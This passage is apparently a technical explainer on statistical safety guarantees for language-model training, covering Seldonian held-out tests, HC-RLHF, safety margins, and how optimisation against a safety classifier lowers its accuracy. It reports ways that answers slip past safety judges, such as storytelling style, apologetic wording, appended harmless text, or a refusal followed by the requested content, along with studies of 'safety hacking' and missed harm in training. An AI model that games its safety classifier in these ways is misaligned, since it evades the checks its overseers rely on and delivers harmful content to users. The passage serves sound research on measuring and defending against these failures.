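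On 4,601 emails with artificially flipped labels, the correction with known noise performed much as it did in the simulations. With logistic regression, it exceeded the limit in 8.2% of runs and lowered the less serious error from 27.2% to 20.5%. A follow-up, *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026), builds a statistical estimator into the same framework. Its guarantee is asymptotic, so it has the same weakness in small samples as the theorem in *Noisy but Valid*.

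### Margins set by hand

Methods for training language models mostly use safety margins that are not computed from measurement error. In Safe RLHF, for example, the threshold for the mean cost went from 0 to −3 after the first round. According to *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the limit $\hat C$ in Safe RLHF and several later methods is a hyperparameter, a constant that the developer picks.

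The lower threshold makes training stricter, but it is hard to say what it protects against. If the cost scores had a standard deviation of 10, the mean over 10,000 answers would have a standard error of 0.1, and a margin for sampling error at the 5% level would be 0.16 points. The three-point margin is far larger, so most of it could only be an allowance for the cost model's bias. Whether it is large enough depends on the size of that bias, which was not used to set the threshold.

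SafeDPO has a parameter that is actually called a safety margin, but it is a different kind of quantity. The method builds on direct preference optimisation and aims at a policy that never gives an unsafe answer. If the preferred answer in a pair is unsafe and the other one is safe, the program swaps them. If both are unsafe, it discards the pair. The loss for each remaining pair is

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(u-\Delta\cdot[\text{safe answer against unsafe answer}]\bigr),$$

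where $\sigma$ is again the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $u$ measures how much more the policy has shifted towards the preferred answer than towards the other one, relative to the starting model. The bracket is 1 for a pair with one safe and one unsafe answer, and 0 otherwise.

The margin $\Delta$ makes the program push harder on mixed pairs. At $u=2$, setting $\Delta=5$ raises the strength of the push from 0.12, its value without a margin, to 0.95. Kim and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ does not change the best possible policy. That policy gives unsafe answers a probability of zero, so $u$ is infinite for every mixed pair and remains infinite after subtracting a finite margin. They report that in practice $\Delta$ can make the trained model safer.

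So $\Delta$ affects how training approaches its goal, whereas a statistical margin moves the goal to allow for errors in the labels. A larger $\Delta$ can also amplify these errors. If both answers in a pair are harmful but the labeller labels one as safe, the program trains the policy towards that answer when it should discard the pair, and $\Delta$ strengthens the effect.

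## What does a safety guarantee for a trained model cover?

A safety margin lowers the target harm rate for training, but the finished policy may still be well above that target, because the multiplier controls only the average rate over the run. Developers who want a guarantee for the model they release therefore need a *held-out safety test*, which checks the finished policy on data not used to train or choose it.

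Such a guarantee has the form

$$\Pr\bigl(p(\hat\pi)\le\alpha\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\delta ,$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that the whole procedure returns. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, distinguish two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The harm limit $\alpha$ applies to the policy and caps the share of its outputs that are harmful. The failure probability $\delta$ applies to the procedure and caps the chance that it returns a policy over the limit. A given policy either meets the limit or does not, so chance enters only through the data. With $\alpha=1\%$ and $\delta=5\%$, a developer who repeated the whole procedure on many new datasets would end up with a policy over 1% at most 5% of the time. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, accordingly treat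 safety as a property of the training algorithm instead of the policy.

The 5% is a share of all repetitions, including those that return no policy, so it is not the chance that a policy which passed is unsafe. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates are just over the limit and 10 are well below it. If the test passes 5% of the unsafe candidates and 80% of the safe ones, it passes 4.5 unsafe and 8 safe policies on average. That means 36% of the released policies are over the limit, even though the guarantee holds.

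### The Seldonian design

The standard recipe for such a guarantee comes from Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). They call their framework Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A simple Seldonian algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the data into a candidate set and a safety set.
2. Train one candidate policy, using only the candidate set.
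3. Use the safety set to compute an upper bound on the candidate's harm that is too low with probability at most $\delta$.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The guarantee comes entirely from the last two steps. *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a UMass tutorial on the framework, says that any method may produce the candidate as long as the method does not use the safety data. Poor training then leads to more rejections without making unsafe releases more common. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), one limitation of a Seldonian algorithm is that it cannot regulate a model that someone else has already trained. A developer could still run the safety test on such a model, but the test can only accept or reject it.

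A candidate trained for usefulness alone would usually fail the test, so training should favour candidates that are likely to pass. The algorithm predicts the test's result from the candidate set, but this prediction tends to be too optimistic because the candidate has adapted to chance features of the same data. The researchers therefore double the width of the confidence interval during training, which UMass calls a hack. The doubling reduces rejections without affecting the guarantee.

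Thomas and colleagues tested the design on simulated treatment of type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets the insulin dose before a meal. An ordinary algorithm often proposed policies that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, a result compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5% at 95% confidence. It found improved policies with one to five months of data. In another experiment, on predicting students' grades, the Seldonian classifiers reliably met all five definitions of fairness, while two established fairness methods each violated at least one.

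"No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition. This is reasonable in the diabetes example, where the patient keeps the old treatment. For a language model, the obvious fallback is the model from before training, which may be much worse than the rejected candidate. The starting model in Safe RLHF, for example, gave harmful answers to more than half of the evaluation prompts. A developer without a safe older model has to withhold the system to benefit from the guarantee.

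### Which upper bound to use

Thomas and colleagues reserve the word "Seldonian" for algorithms whose bounds hold for any distribution of the data, such as those from Hoeffding's inequality. They call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on an approximation such as Student's t-test. Approximate bounds are usually much tighter, so a quasi-Seldonian algorithm needs less data to return a solution.

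Hoeffding's inequality and the t-test are both poor choices for yes-or-no harm labels, and the exact binomial test is better. With a limit of 1% and a failure probability of 5%, Hoeffding's inequality requires 14,979 reference labels even if none is harmful, while the exact test requires 299. The t-test is unsafe here because, unlike the exact test, it estimates the noise from the sample. If the sample contains no harmful outputs, its standard deviation is zero and so is the upper bound on the harm rate. A policy with a harm rate of 1% produces 100 harmless outputs in a row 37% of the time and would then pass the t-test, even though the test's nominal error rate is 5%.

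### Why the training data cannot serve as the test

Suppose a developer trains twenty policies, all with true harm rates just over the limit, and tests each one independently at the 5% level. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%.$$

If the developer releases whichever policy passes, the failure probability is 64% instead of 5%. This probability may be lower or higher when the tests share data. In the worst case, as Thomas and colleagues note, it is the number of candidates times $\delta$, capped at 100%.

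Training searches through far more than twenty policies. Every update produces a new one, and the process favours policies that look good on the training data, including those that look good by luck. Bonferroni's correction, which divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates, works well for short lists. With twenty candidates, each one needs 597 clean reference labels instead of 299, and even with a million candidates, each needs only 1,673. But a model with 3 billion parameters of 16 bits each has $2^{48\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, and correcting for all of them would take more than 3 trillion labels. If the test uses fresh data, the developer has to correct only for the candidates that reach it.

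A developer with several finished candidates can use part of the held-out data to choose one and the rest to test it, or test all of them with a correction for multiple testing. Both approaches struggle when there are many candidates and the data are noisy (Cho, Evnine and Kallus, 2025). *CSPI-MT* (2024) addresses this problem by choosing which candidates are worth testing, and aims to avoid overly strict checks that reject good policies. However, its tests are calibrated only asymptotically, so their error rates may differ from the intended level in small samples.

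Another solution is for the developer to order the candidates in advance from most cautious to most useful, test each in turn at the full 5% level until one fails, and release the last one that passed. An unsafe release can happen only if the first unsafe candidate in the order passes, which has at most a 5% chance.

Retraining after failed tests increases the chance of eventually approving an unsafe policy. If a developer tests each new policy at the 5% level on fresh data, and every policy is just over the limit, the chance of approving one within 14 attempts is 51%. Testing successive policies at 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on keeps the total chance of approving an unsafe policy below 5%. The first attempt then needs 368 clean labels, and each later attempt needs about 69 more than the one before.

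A developer can reuse the same safety prompts for every attempt if they learn only that the previous candidates failed. Since the procedure stops at the first pass, every earlier attempt must have failed, so the developer could have planned the whole series of candidates in advance. But if someone reads the harmful answers from a failed test and trains the next candidate to avoid them, that candidate depends on the safety data and the bound no longer holds.

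### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian design to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF, which maximises a reward while keeping the mean score from a learned cost model below a threshold $\tau$. HC-RLHF splits a set of prompts. The candidate model answers the prompts in the safety set, and the cost model scores the answers.

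During training, HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the mean cost with a stricter one:

$$\text{mean cost}+K(\delta)\times\text{standard deviation of cost}\ \le\ \tau,$$

$$K(\delta)=4\,w(B)+2\,w(n_s),\qquad\text{where}\quad w(n)=\frac{t_{1-\delta,n-1}}{\sqrt n}.$$

$B$ is the batch size, $n_s$ is the number of safety prompts, and $t$ is the quantile of Student's distribution, about 1.28 for a $\delta$ of 10% and large samples. The term with $B$ allows for the noise in the small batches used in training. The term with $n_s$ predicts the width of the confidence interval in the later safety test. The two scaling coefficients, 4 and 2, make the limit stricter, because a policy updated many times on the same data looks safer on that data than it is. Chittepu and colleagues chose both coefficients by experiment.

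These settings create a wide margin. With 4,000 safety prompts and a batch of 128 answers (32 on each of four processors), $K$ is about 0.5. If the cost scores have a standard deviation of 10, training has to bring the mean cost about 5 points below the threshold, while the safety test requires a margin of only 0.2 points.

Including the standard deviation also changes which answers training favours, because it adds a penalty that grows with the squared distance between an answer's cost and the mean. At $K=0.5$, answers more than two standard deviations safer than average receive a larger penalty than slightly less safe ones. The added penalty reduces the spread of costs, so very safe answers can do less to offset harmful ones.

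After training, the safety test computes

$$U=\bar C+\frac{s}{\sqrt{n_s}}\,t_{1-\delta,n_s-1},$$

where $\bar C$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs on the safety prompts. The proof that this controls the failure probability is short:

1. The procedure fails only if it returns a candidate whose true mean cost is above the threshold.
2. It returns a candidate only if $U$ is at or below the threshold.
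3. So in every failure, the true mean cost is above $U$.
4. The candidate was fixed before the test, so the t-test ensures that this happens with probability at most $\delta$.

The fourth step requires the reward and cost models to be independent of the safety prompts too, because their scores shape the candidate.

The printed algorithm mistakenly compares $U$, computed from the raw costs, with zero instead of $\tau$. This makes no difference when $\tau$ is zero, but with a threshold of $\tau = -9$ the test would accept a candidate with a mean cost of −1. Subtracting $\tau$ from every cost fixes the problem.

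The proof also assumes that the estimates are normally distributed, which makes HC-RLHF quasi-Seldonian by the definition of Thomas and colleagues. They warn against assuming normality just to call a t-test method Seldonian. With 4,000 prompts, the normal approximation is probably good. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires bounded costs but not normality. If the costs ranged from −30 to 30, the width would be about 1.0 point instead of 0.2.

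### Thirty trials without a failure

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B, and compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 100 new prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With the Llama model, HC-RLHF won 46 prompts and lost 29 on harmlessness, and won 55 and lost 30 on helpfulness. The results for Qwen2.5-3B were similar. Two equally harmless models would show a gap at least as large as 46 to 29 in about one in 15 such comparisons. HC-RLHF also trains under a stricter limit, so Safe RLHF might have done just as well on harmlessness if its limit had been lower.

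To test the guarantee, the researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model, with 1,000 resampled training prompts, a threshold of 0 and a $\delta$ of 10%. No run returned a model that was unsafe according to the cost model's scores on a large held-out set. At 95% confidence, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, just under the 10% that the guarantee allows.

All 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the results would have been the same without it. The results are evidence that training with a wide margin gives a low mean cost, but they do not show how well the test catches unsafe models. To measure that, the researchers would have needed candidates close to the threshold.

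A further experiment varied the threshold for Llama3.2-3B, with 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. The HC-RLHF models met all five thresholds (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), but the Safe RLHF models met only the first three. Each result comes from a single run, which Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge is too little to estimate a failure rate. Failures of Safe RLHF are to be expected at demanding thresholds because it aims for a mean cost exactly at the threshold, with no safety margin.

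### The theorem bounds a score

The theorem for HC-RLHF limits the mean output of a learned cost model. If the cost model gives low scores to some kind of harmful answer, a policy can produce many such answers and still pass. More safety prompts would make the estimate of that mean more precise, but they would not correct the cost model's errors.

Even the zero point of the scores is arbitrary here, because Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons, without the harmful-or-harmless labels that fix the zero in Safe RLHF. If every cost came out 100 points lower, practically every policy would meet a threshold of zero. The theorem would still be correct, but passing the test would not be evidence that a policy is safe.

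Even if zero on the cost scale were meaningful, a limit on the mean cost would not limit the harm rate. The stricter training constraint hardly helps, because if the mean is half a standard deviation below the threshold, up to 80% of the answers can still be above it, by Cantelli's inequality.

Berducci and Grosu avoid this problem by assigning a cost of 1 to a safety violation and 0 otherwise, but the bound still covers only the harms that the labels record. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not prevent undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

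A limit on the harm rate also does not guarantee a harmless answer to any particular prompt. A policy can meet a 1% limit even if every attack succeeds, provided that attacks make up only 0.5% of prompts and all other answers are harmless. Pandit and colleagues argue that resisting such attacks requires guarantees for individual answers. Their own method does not provide these guarantees, because its penalty also acts on a mean.

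### Adding the classifier's errors to the bound

A developer needs a bound on the labelling error to turn a test of measured harm into a test of true harm. The cost model has to give each answer a yes-or-no label, for example by flagging every answer that scores above a cut-off. The true harm rate is then the flag rate plus the average labelling error, as in prediction-powered inference.

A large sample of the candidate's outputs gives an upper bound $U_q$ on the flag rate, which fails with probability $\delta_1$. Reference labels on a random sample of the same candidate's outputs give an upper bound $U_e$ on the average error, which fails with probability $\delta_2$. Both bounds hold with probability at least $1-\delta_1-\delta_2$, even if their failures are related. So if $\delta_1+\delta_2=\delta$, the developer can certify the policy when $U_q+U_e\le\alpha$. Thomas and colleagues also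 split $\delta$, giving half to each bound, when they need both an upper and a lower bound.

The reference labels have to come from the final candidate. Training can increase the classifier's errors as the policy adapts to it, and an older sample would miss that increase.

The table applies this to the running example, with the same 100,000 judged outputs and 2,000 reference labels as in the prediction-powered inference example. Most of the uncertainty comes from the reference labels, so they should get most of the 5%.

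| Quantity | Estimate | Upper bound | Share of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 2.60% | 2.72% | 1% |
| Average labelling error | −1.95% | −1.39% | 4% |
| True harm rate | 0.65% | 1.32% | 5% |

The bound is above 1%, so the procedure returns nothing. An even split would give a bound of 1.37%. About 12,000 reference labels with the same proportion of errors would bring the bound below 1%. With human labels alone, about 2,300 would be enough if 0.65% of the sampled outputs were harmful.

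When the classifier raises few false alarms, the developer can more simply count every flagged output as harmful, without checking any of them, and add an upper bound on missed harm. Suppose a classifier flags 0.6% of 100,000 outputs, and reviewers find nothing harmful in a random sample of 2,000 unflagged ones. The flag rate is then at most 0.66%, with a failure probability of 1%, and missed harm is at most 0.16%, with a failure probability of 4%. The true harm rate is therefore at most 0.82%, so the policy passes.

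The 5% budget has to cover every claim that the certificate depends on. If the developer may test three candidates, each gets a third of the budget, which must then be split between the flag rate and the labelling error. If the developer instead bounds TPR and FPR once on a shared calibration set, the part of the budget for labelling error doesn't have to be divided among the candidates. This requires fewer labels but assumes that the error rates are the same for every candidate.

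### Prompts that change after release

All these bounds apply to the distribution that the safety prompts came from. Chittepu and colleagues say explicitly that their guarantee assumes the same distribution in training and in use, and that users may rephrase requests to evade detection. No sample of old prompts can bound the effect of such a change, so a smaller $\delta$ does not help. The change needs its own allowance $b$, and the condition for release becomes

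$$U_q+U_e+b\ \le\ \alpha .$$

In theory, $b$ can be the total variation distance between the old and new prompt distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of prompts. If this distance is 0.3%, the harm rate can rise by at most 0.3 percentage points. But nobody can measure the distance for free text, because most long prompts occur only once.

A developer may find it easier to limit how much more common any kind of prompt can become. If no kind becomes more than twice as common, the harm rate can at most double. The developer can then test against 0.5% instead of 1%, which takes 598 clean reference labels instead of 299.

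Dividing prompts into groups often gives a tighter bound. Suppose 99% of prompts are ordinary, with a harm rate of 0.2%, and 1% are attacks, half of which succeed. The overall harm rate is 0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 50%, or about 0.7%. If attacks rise to 2% of prompts, the rate becomes 1.2%, even though the model has not changed. The limit of 1% holds as long as attacks make up no more than 1.6% of prompts, and a developer can monitor that share after release. In practice, the harm rate in each group is an estimate, so each needs an upper bound and its own part of $\delta$.

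This calculation fails if users invent an attack that belongs to none of the tested groups. A new attack could succeed up to 100% of the time, so the allowance has to equal the attack's share of prompts, which developers can only assume before release. If they assume 0.3%, the allowance has to be 0.3 percentage points.

After release, the developer can label random samples of real traffic. If weekly tests share a 5% failure probability over a year, each test needs 692 outputs, all labelled harmless, to support a limit of 1%. A policy with a true harm rate of 0.2% would pass such a test only 25% of the time, so a practical plan needs larger samples that allow a few harmful outputs. The labels also cover only prompts that users have already sent, so a new attack can push the harm rate over the limit for days before the next test detects it.

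## What changes when the model is optimised against the classifier?

Training changes the model's answers, so the classifier's error rates can change even when users keep sending the same prompts. Calculating margins from an existing calibration set relies on TPR and FPR staying fixed. But the penalty favours any policy change that reduces the number of flags, including changes that only make the classifier's labels less accurate. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes the same pattern in benchmarks, reward signals and safety metrics, where scores can improve while the property they stand for remains uncertain.

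### Three ways for measured harm to fall

In the misclassification identity, $q=\mathrm{TPR}\,p+\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-p)$, all three quantities on the right can change during training. A small change in $q$ is then

$$dq=(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,dp+p\;d\mathrm{TPR}+(1-p)\;d\mathrm{FPR}.$$

Measured harm falls if the policy does less harm, which is the only change the developer wants. It also falls if the classifier misses more of the harm, or if the policy avoids harmless outputs that trigger false alarms.

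Suppose a policy starts with a true harm rate of 3%, and the classifier of the running example flags 4.64% of its outputs. After training, the true harm rate is 1.5%, the TPR has fallen from 0.90 to 0.60 and the FPR from 2% to 1.5%, so the classifier flags 2.38%. The drop in the true harm rate accounts for about 1.1 points of the fall in $q$, the lower TPR for 0.7 and the lower FPR for 0.5. For changes this large, the formula is exact if each factor is the average of its values before and after training. A developer who still uses the old error rates would estimate a harm rate of 0.43%, less than a third of the true rate.

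Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model flags some refusals for their wording. A policy can lower its measured harm by rewording these refusals to avoid the false alarms. The enforced limit still allows the same number of flags, so harmful outputs can take the place of the false alarms.

With 20,000 harmless calibration labels, the safety margin in the running example was 0.21 points, and the training program had to keep $q$ at or below 2.69%. The table shows the true harm rate of a policy with $q$ at exactly 2.69%.

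| Change during training | TPR | FPR | True harm rate when $q$ = 2.69% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 2.0% | 0.79% |
| More harm missed | 0.60 | 2.0% | 1.19% |
| Fewer false alarms | 0.90 | 1.5% | 1.35% |
| Both | 0.60 | 1.5% | 2.03% |

The margin is used up once the TPR drops below about 0.71 or the FPR drops below about 1.8%. The wider margin that comes from using only 2,000 harmless labels would still be enough if the TPR fell to 0.38. Adding calibration labels shrinks the margin, so it protects against smaller drops in these rates.

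The TPR can fall even if training never finds a new weakness in the classifier. Of the 3% harmful outputs at the start, the classifier flags 2.7 points and misses 0.3. The penalty acts only on flagged outputs. If training removes 90% of the flagged harm and leaves the missed harm alone, 0.27 and 0.30 points remain, and the TPR is 0.47. The true harm rate has nevertheless fallen from 3% to 0.57%, which is a good result. The dangerous case is growth in the *amount* of missed harm, $p\,(1-\mathrm{TPR})$. Flagged harm can never exceed $q$, so

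$$p\ \le\ q+p\,(1-\mathrm{TPR}),$$

and a policy can exceed the limit while $q$ stays below it only if there is enough missed harm to make up the difference.

### Safety judges react to style

A simple change of writing style can lower the TPR by 19 points, enough to use up the margin above. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in three styles. Human labels stayed practically the same. When the answers read like stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. The share missed rose from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 missed no more harmful answers than before, but its FPR rose from 12% to 18%. Each share is based on only 50 answers, so the sizes are rough. Rewriting the answers as bullet points made little difference.

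Deliberate changes to the answers caused far more errors. When Eiras and colleagues appended a long harmless passage to each answer, WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original answers, missed every harmful one.

Tone can also affect safety judgements. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added apologetic wording to answers before language models compared them for safety. This shifted the win rate by more than 2% for 9 of 11 judges, and by more than 10% for the most sensitive. Longer wording shifted it by less than 2.5% for every judge. A policy optimised to be judged safe might therefore gain from apologising while still giving the harmful answer.

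The error rates also depend on which model wrote the answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with human labels on answers that four models gave under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for direct requests to Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% for a larger Gemma model. These figures are weak evidence about ordinary outputs, because people labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. Only 1,437 of those 6,642 answers were harmful.

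That low share is partly a result of searching for flagged answers. One of the attacks tries each request up to 10,000 times and succeeds if any answer is flagged, so it collects false alarms. In one comparison it looked like the strongest attack, but it was the weakest after a correction for the judge's precision. By the same logic, a search for useful outputs that aren't flagged can find harmful ones that were missed.

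### Safety hacking

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses a simple version of this search. A fixed model writes $N$ answers to a prompt. A safety filter discards those it classifies as harmful, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring answer from the rest. *Safety hacking* occurs when the chosen answer is harmful despite having passed the filter.

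The failure has two stages. First, the filter lets some harmful answers through (*contamination*). Selection by reward then makes them more common among the final answers than among the accepted ones (*amplification*). The amount of amplification depends on the highest reward scores, since only the top-scoring answer is selected.

For any reward score $t$, let $A_t$ be the chance that a single sampled answer is safe, passes the filter and scores above $t$. Let $B_t$ be the same chance for a harmful answer. Then the probability $H_N$ of safety hacking satisfies

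$$(1-A_t)^N-(1-A_t-B_t)^N\ \le\ H_N\ \le\ 1-(1-B_t)^N+(1-A_t-B_t)^N .$$

The left side is the probability that at least one accepted harmful answer scores above $t$ and no accepted safe answer does, in which case a harmful answer wins. The right side follows from the opposite case, where at least one accepted safe answer scores above $t$ and no accepted harmful answer does, so a safe answer wins.

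If 1 in 1,000 answers is safe and scores above $t$, and 1 in 100 is harmful and scores above $t$, the probability of safety hacking with 200 samples is between 71% and 98%. If no safe answer can score above $t$, the lower bound becomes $1-(1-B_t)^N$, where $B_t$ is the probability that an answer is harmful and scores above $t$, and $N$ is the number of samples. With $B_t=1\%$, the lower bound is 63% for 100 samples and 99% for 500.

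As $N$ grows, the probability that the highest-scoring accepted answer is harmful tends to 1 if there is a score threshold, rising with $N$, above which there are almost no safe answers but ever more harmful ones. Wachi and colleagues show that this happens when the reward model's errors are normally distributed in the upper tail and have a larger spread on accepted harmful answers than on accepted safe ones. The result holds however small the share of harmful answers is, and even if the safe answers are truly better by a fixed amount, however large.

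A small average error in the filter does not prevent harmful answers. In the paper's example, a model gives a safe answer with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a harmful one with probability $\varepsilon$. The filter accepts both, and the reward model scores the harmful answer slightly higher, so the method returns the harmful answer whenever it appears among the $N$ samples. This happens with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1% and the filter accepts safety scores of 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, the filter's root-mean-square error can be as low as 0.025, but with 3,000 samples the method returns a harmful answer 95% of the time.

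A simulation closely matches the theory. In it, 39% of candidates are safe and pass the filter, 1% are harmful and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The true reward is 0.8 for the safe candidates and 0.2 for the harmful ones that pass, but the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for the safe group and 1.0 for the harmful group. As the number of candidates increases from one to 8,192, the rate of safety hacking rises from 0.023 to 0.9996 and the average true reward falls from 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among accepted candidates keeps the rate near its starting value. When the errors have the same standard deviation in both groups, safety hacking disappears by 32 candidates, so a larger search can also make the result safer.

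The effect was smaller in the experiment with language models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and a reward model from the Safe RLHF project ranked the ones it accepted. Safety hacking rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. At 256 samples, only 1.6% of cases had no safe answer available. In another 11.7%, a harmful answer outscored every safe one.

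Wachi and colleagues then replaced the reward model with Skywork-Reward-V2 and kept the same answers and filter decisions. This time safety hacking fell to 6.8% as the number of samples grew. Since the filter had let through the same harmful answers, the difference came entirely from how the reward models ranked the answers.

The percentages are less reliable, because they use the HarmBench classifier's labels as a proxy for true harm. On the 100 original answers that Eiras and colleagues used, this classifier had an FPR of 22%. Its FPR must be much lower here, since it labelled only about 9% of accepted answers harmful, but an FPR of a few percent would be enough to distort the result. Some of the rise to 13.4% could come from harmless answers that the reward model scores highly and the HarmBench classifier wrongly labels harmful.

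The paper also studies selection among finished answers from a fixed model, whereas training can move the model towards kinds of answers it rarely or never gave before. Wachi and colleagues suggest that methods that repeatedly use the two scores to steer generation may amplify filter errors more, but their results do not establish this.

### Evidence from training

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with Jev, a commercial safety judge that returns a probability of harm. For harmful prompts, the reward was one minus that probability. Two other judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, labelled the answers for measurement only.

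Lee, Moon and colleagues track answers to harmful prompts that a reference judge labels harmful but Jev passes with at least 93% confidence. They report these answers as a share of all harmful answers, which is roughly one minus the TPR, and as a share of all answers, which is the amount of missed harm. They call it concentration when the first share rises while the second falls, and escape when the second rises.

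Missed harm, as judged by Qwen3Guard, fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the drop was significant in seven. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers. The missed share of the remaining harm rose in most comparisons. This matches the earlier calculation, in which the penalty removes flagged harm faster than missed harm, so both the TPR and the true harm rate fall.

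Turning Jev's probability into a yes-or-no label changed the result. In both Llama runs with this reward, missed harm rose significantly, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. The success rate on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, still fell from 28.7% to 16.3% and 16.7%, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have approved the reward.

This is awkward for a limit on the harm rate, which needs a cost of 1 or 0. One possible reason is that yes-or-no rewards give sparse feedback. The algorithm compares eight answers to the same prompt and learns nothing if all eight receive the same reward. This happened for 92% of harmful prompts with the yes-or-no label and for 70–75% with the probability. A developer could train on the probability and use yes-or-no labels only to adjust the multiplier and test the policy, though the study did not try this.

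With WildGuard as the reward, missed harm rose in both runs when gpt-oss was the reference judge, but did not rise when Qwen3Guard was. In one run the increase was significant, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the answers that accounted for this increase opened with a refusal and then gave the requested content, though nobody checked these answers by hand.

The available human labels give reason for caution about all of these figures. Two annotators reviewed 200 answers from late in training, taken from two runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. Of the answers that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, they judged 13.3% harmful, so the reference judges overstated missed harm seven- to ninefold. Agreement between the annotators was only 0.21, where 0 is chance. Much of the apparent missed harm consists of borderline answers whose true label is unclear. The audit did not cover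 the runs with yes-or-no rewards.

The experiments may also understate the danger in constrained training. For harmful prompts, the reward depended only on how safe the answer looked, so a harmful answer that the classifier missed earned no more than a refusal. Under a harm limit, the policy also earns reward for helpfulness, so an unflagged harmful answer can earn more than a refusal.

### Limits on divergence from a reference policy

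Wachi and colleagues work out how far amplification can go when a policy has to stay close to a reference distribution, here the answers that pass the filter. For each output, take its probability under the optimised policy divided by its probability under the reference distribution. The *coverage coefficient* $C$ is the average of the square of this ratio over the reference distribution. It is 1 if nothing has changed and grows as the policy concentrates on fewer outputs. If a share $\kappa$ of the accepted outputs is harmful to begin with, the share after optimisation is at most

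$$\kappa+\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)} .$$

With $\kappa=1\%$ and $C=5$, this gives 0.01 + √(4 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 21%. A policy reaches this worst case if it makes every harmful accepted output about 21 times as likely as before and all others about 0.8 times as likely.

Training programs usually limit the KL divergence instead. This is the average logarithm of the same ratio over the new policy's outputs, measured in nats. The table gives the smallest value of each measure that allows the harmful share to rise from 1% to a given level.

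| Harmful share after optimisation | Coverage coefficient | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 0.004 nats |
| 5% | 1.16 | 0.04 nats |
| 21% | 5 | 0.46 nats |
| 100% | 100 | 4.6 nats |

Training goes far beyond these values. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports results for policies at 50 to more than 200 nats from their starting model. At such distances, the bound allows a policy that gives only harmful answers, all of which the classifier misses. This is the worst case, and most of the divergence in real training comes from other changes, such as style. But a divergence limit strict enough to guarantee a low harm rate would allow almost no training.

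A formula in Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, shows why the multiplier does not help. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi(y|x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the classifier gives a missed harmful answer the same cost $c$ as a safe one, changing $\lambda$ doesn't affect their relative probability. Only the reward and $\beta$ change it. Lee, Moon and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.001 in their main runs. At the optimum for that value, a reward advantage of 0.01 would multiply an answer's probability relative to a rival's by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Training stops long before the policy reaches this optimum, so the $\beta$ penalty slows the change more than it limits where the policy ends up.

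Restricting divergence also keeps the harm present at the start. In the simulation by Wachi and colleagues, a method that limits $C$ to 5 kept safety hacking between 1.5% and 2.4%, compared with a bound of about 34%. But with the Skywork reward model, the method produced more safety hacking than taking the top answer (8.7% against 6.8%), because in that case a stronger preference for high reward favoured safe answers.

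### A separate classifier for evaluation

A developer can keep one classifier out of policy training and use it only to measure the policy. This reveals errors specific to the classifier used in training, but it works less well for the many errors that safety classifiers share.

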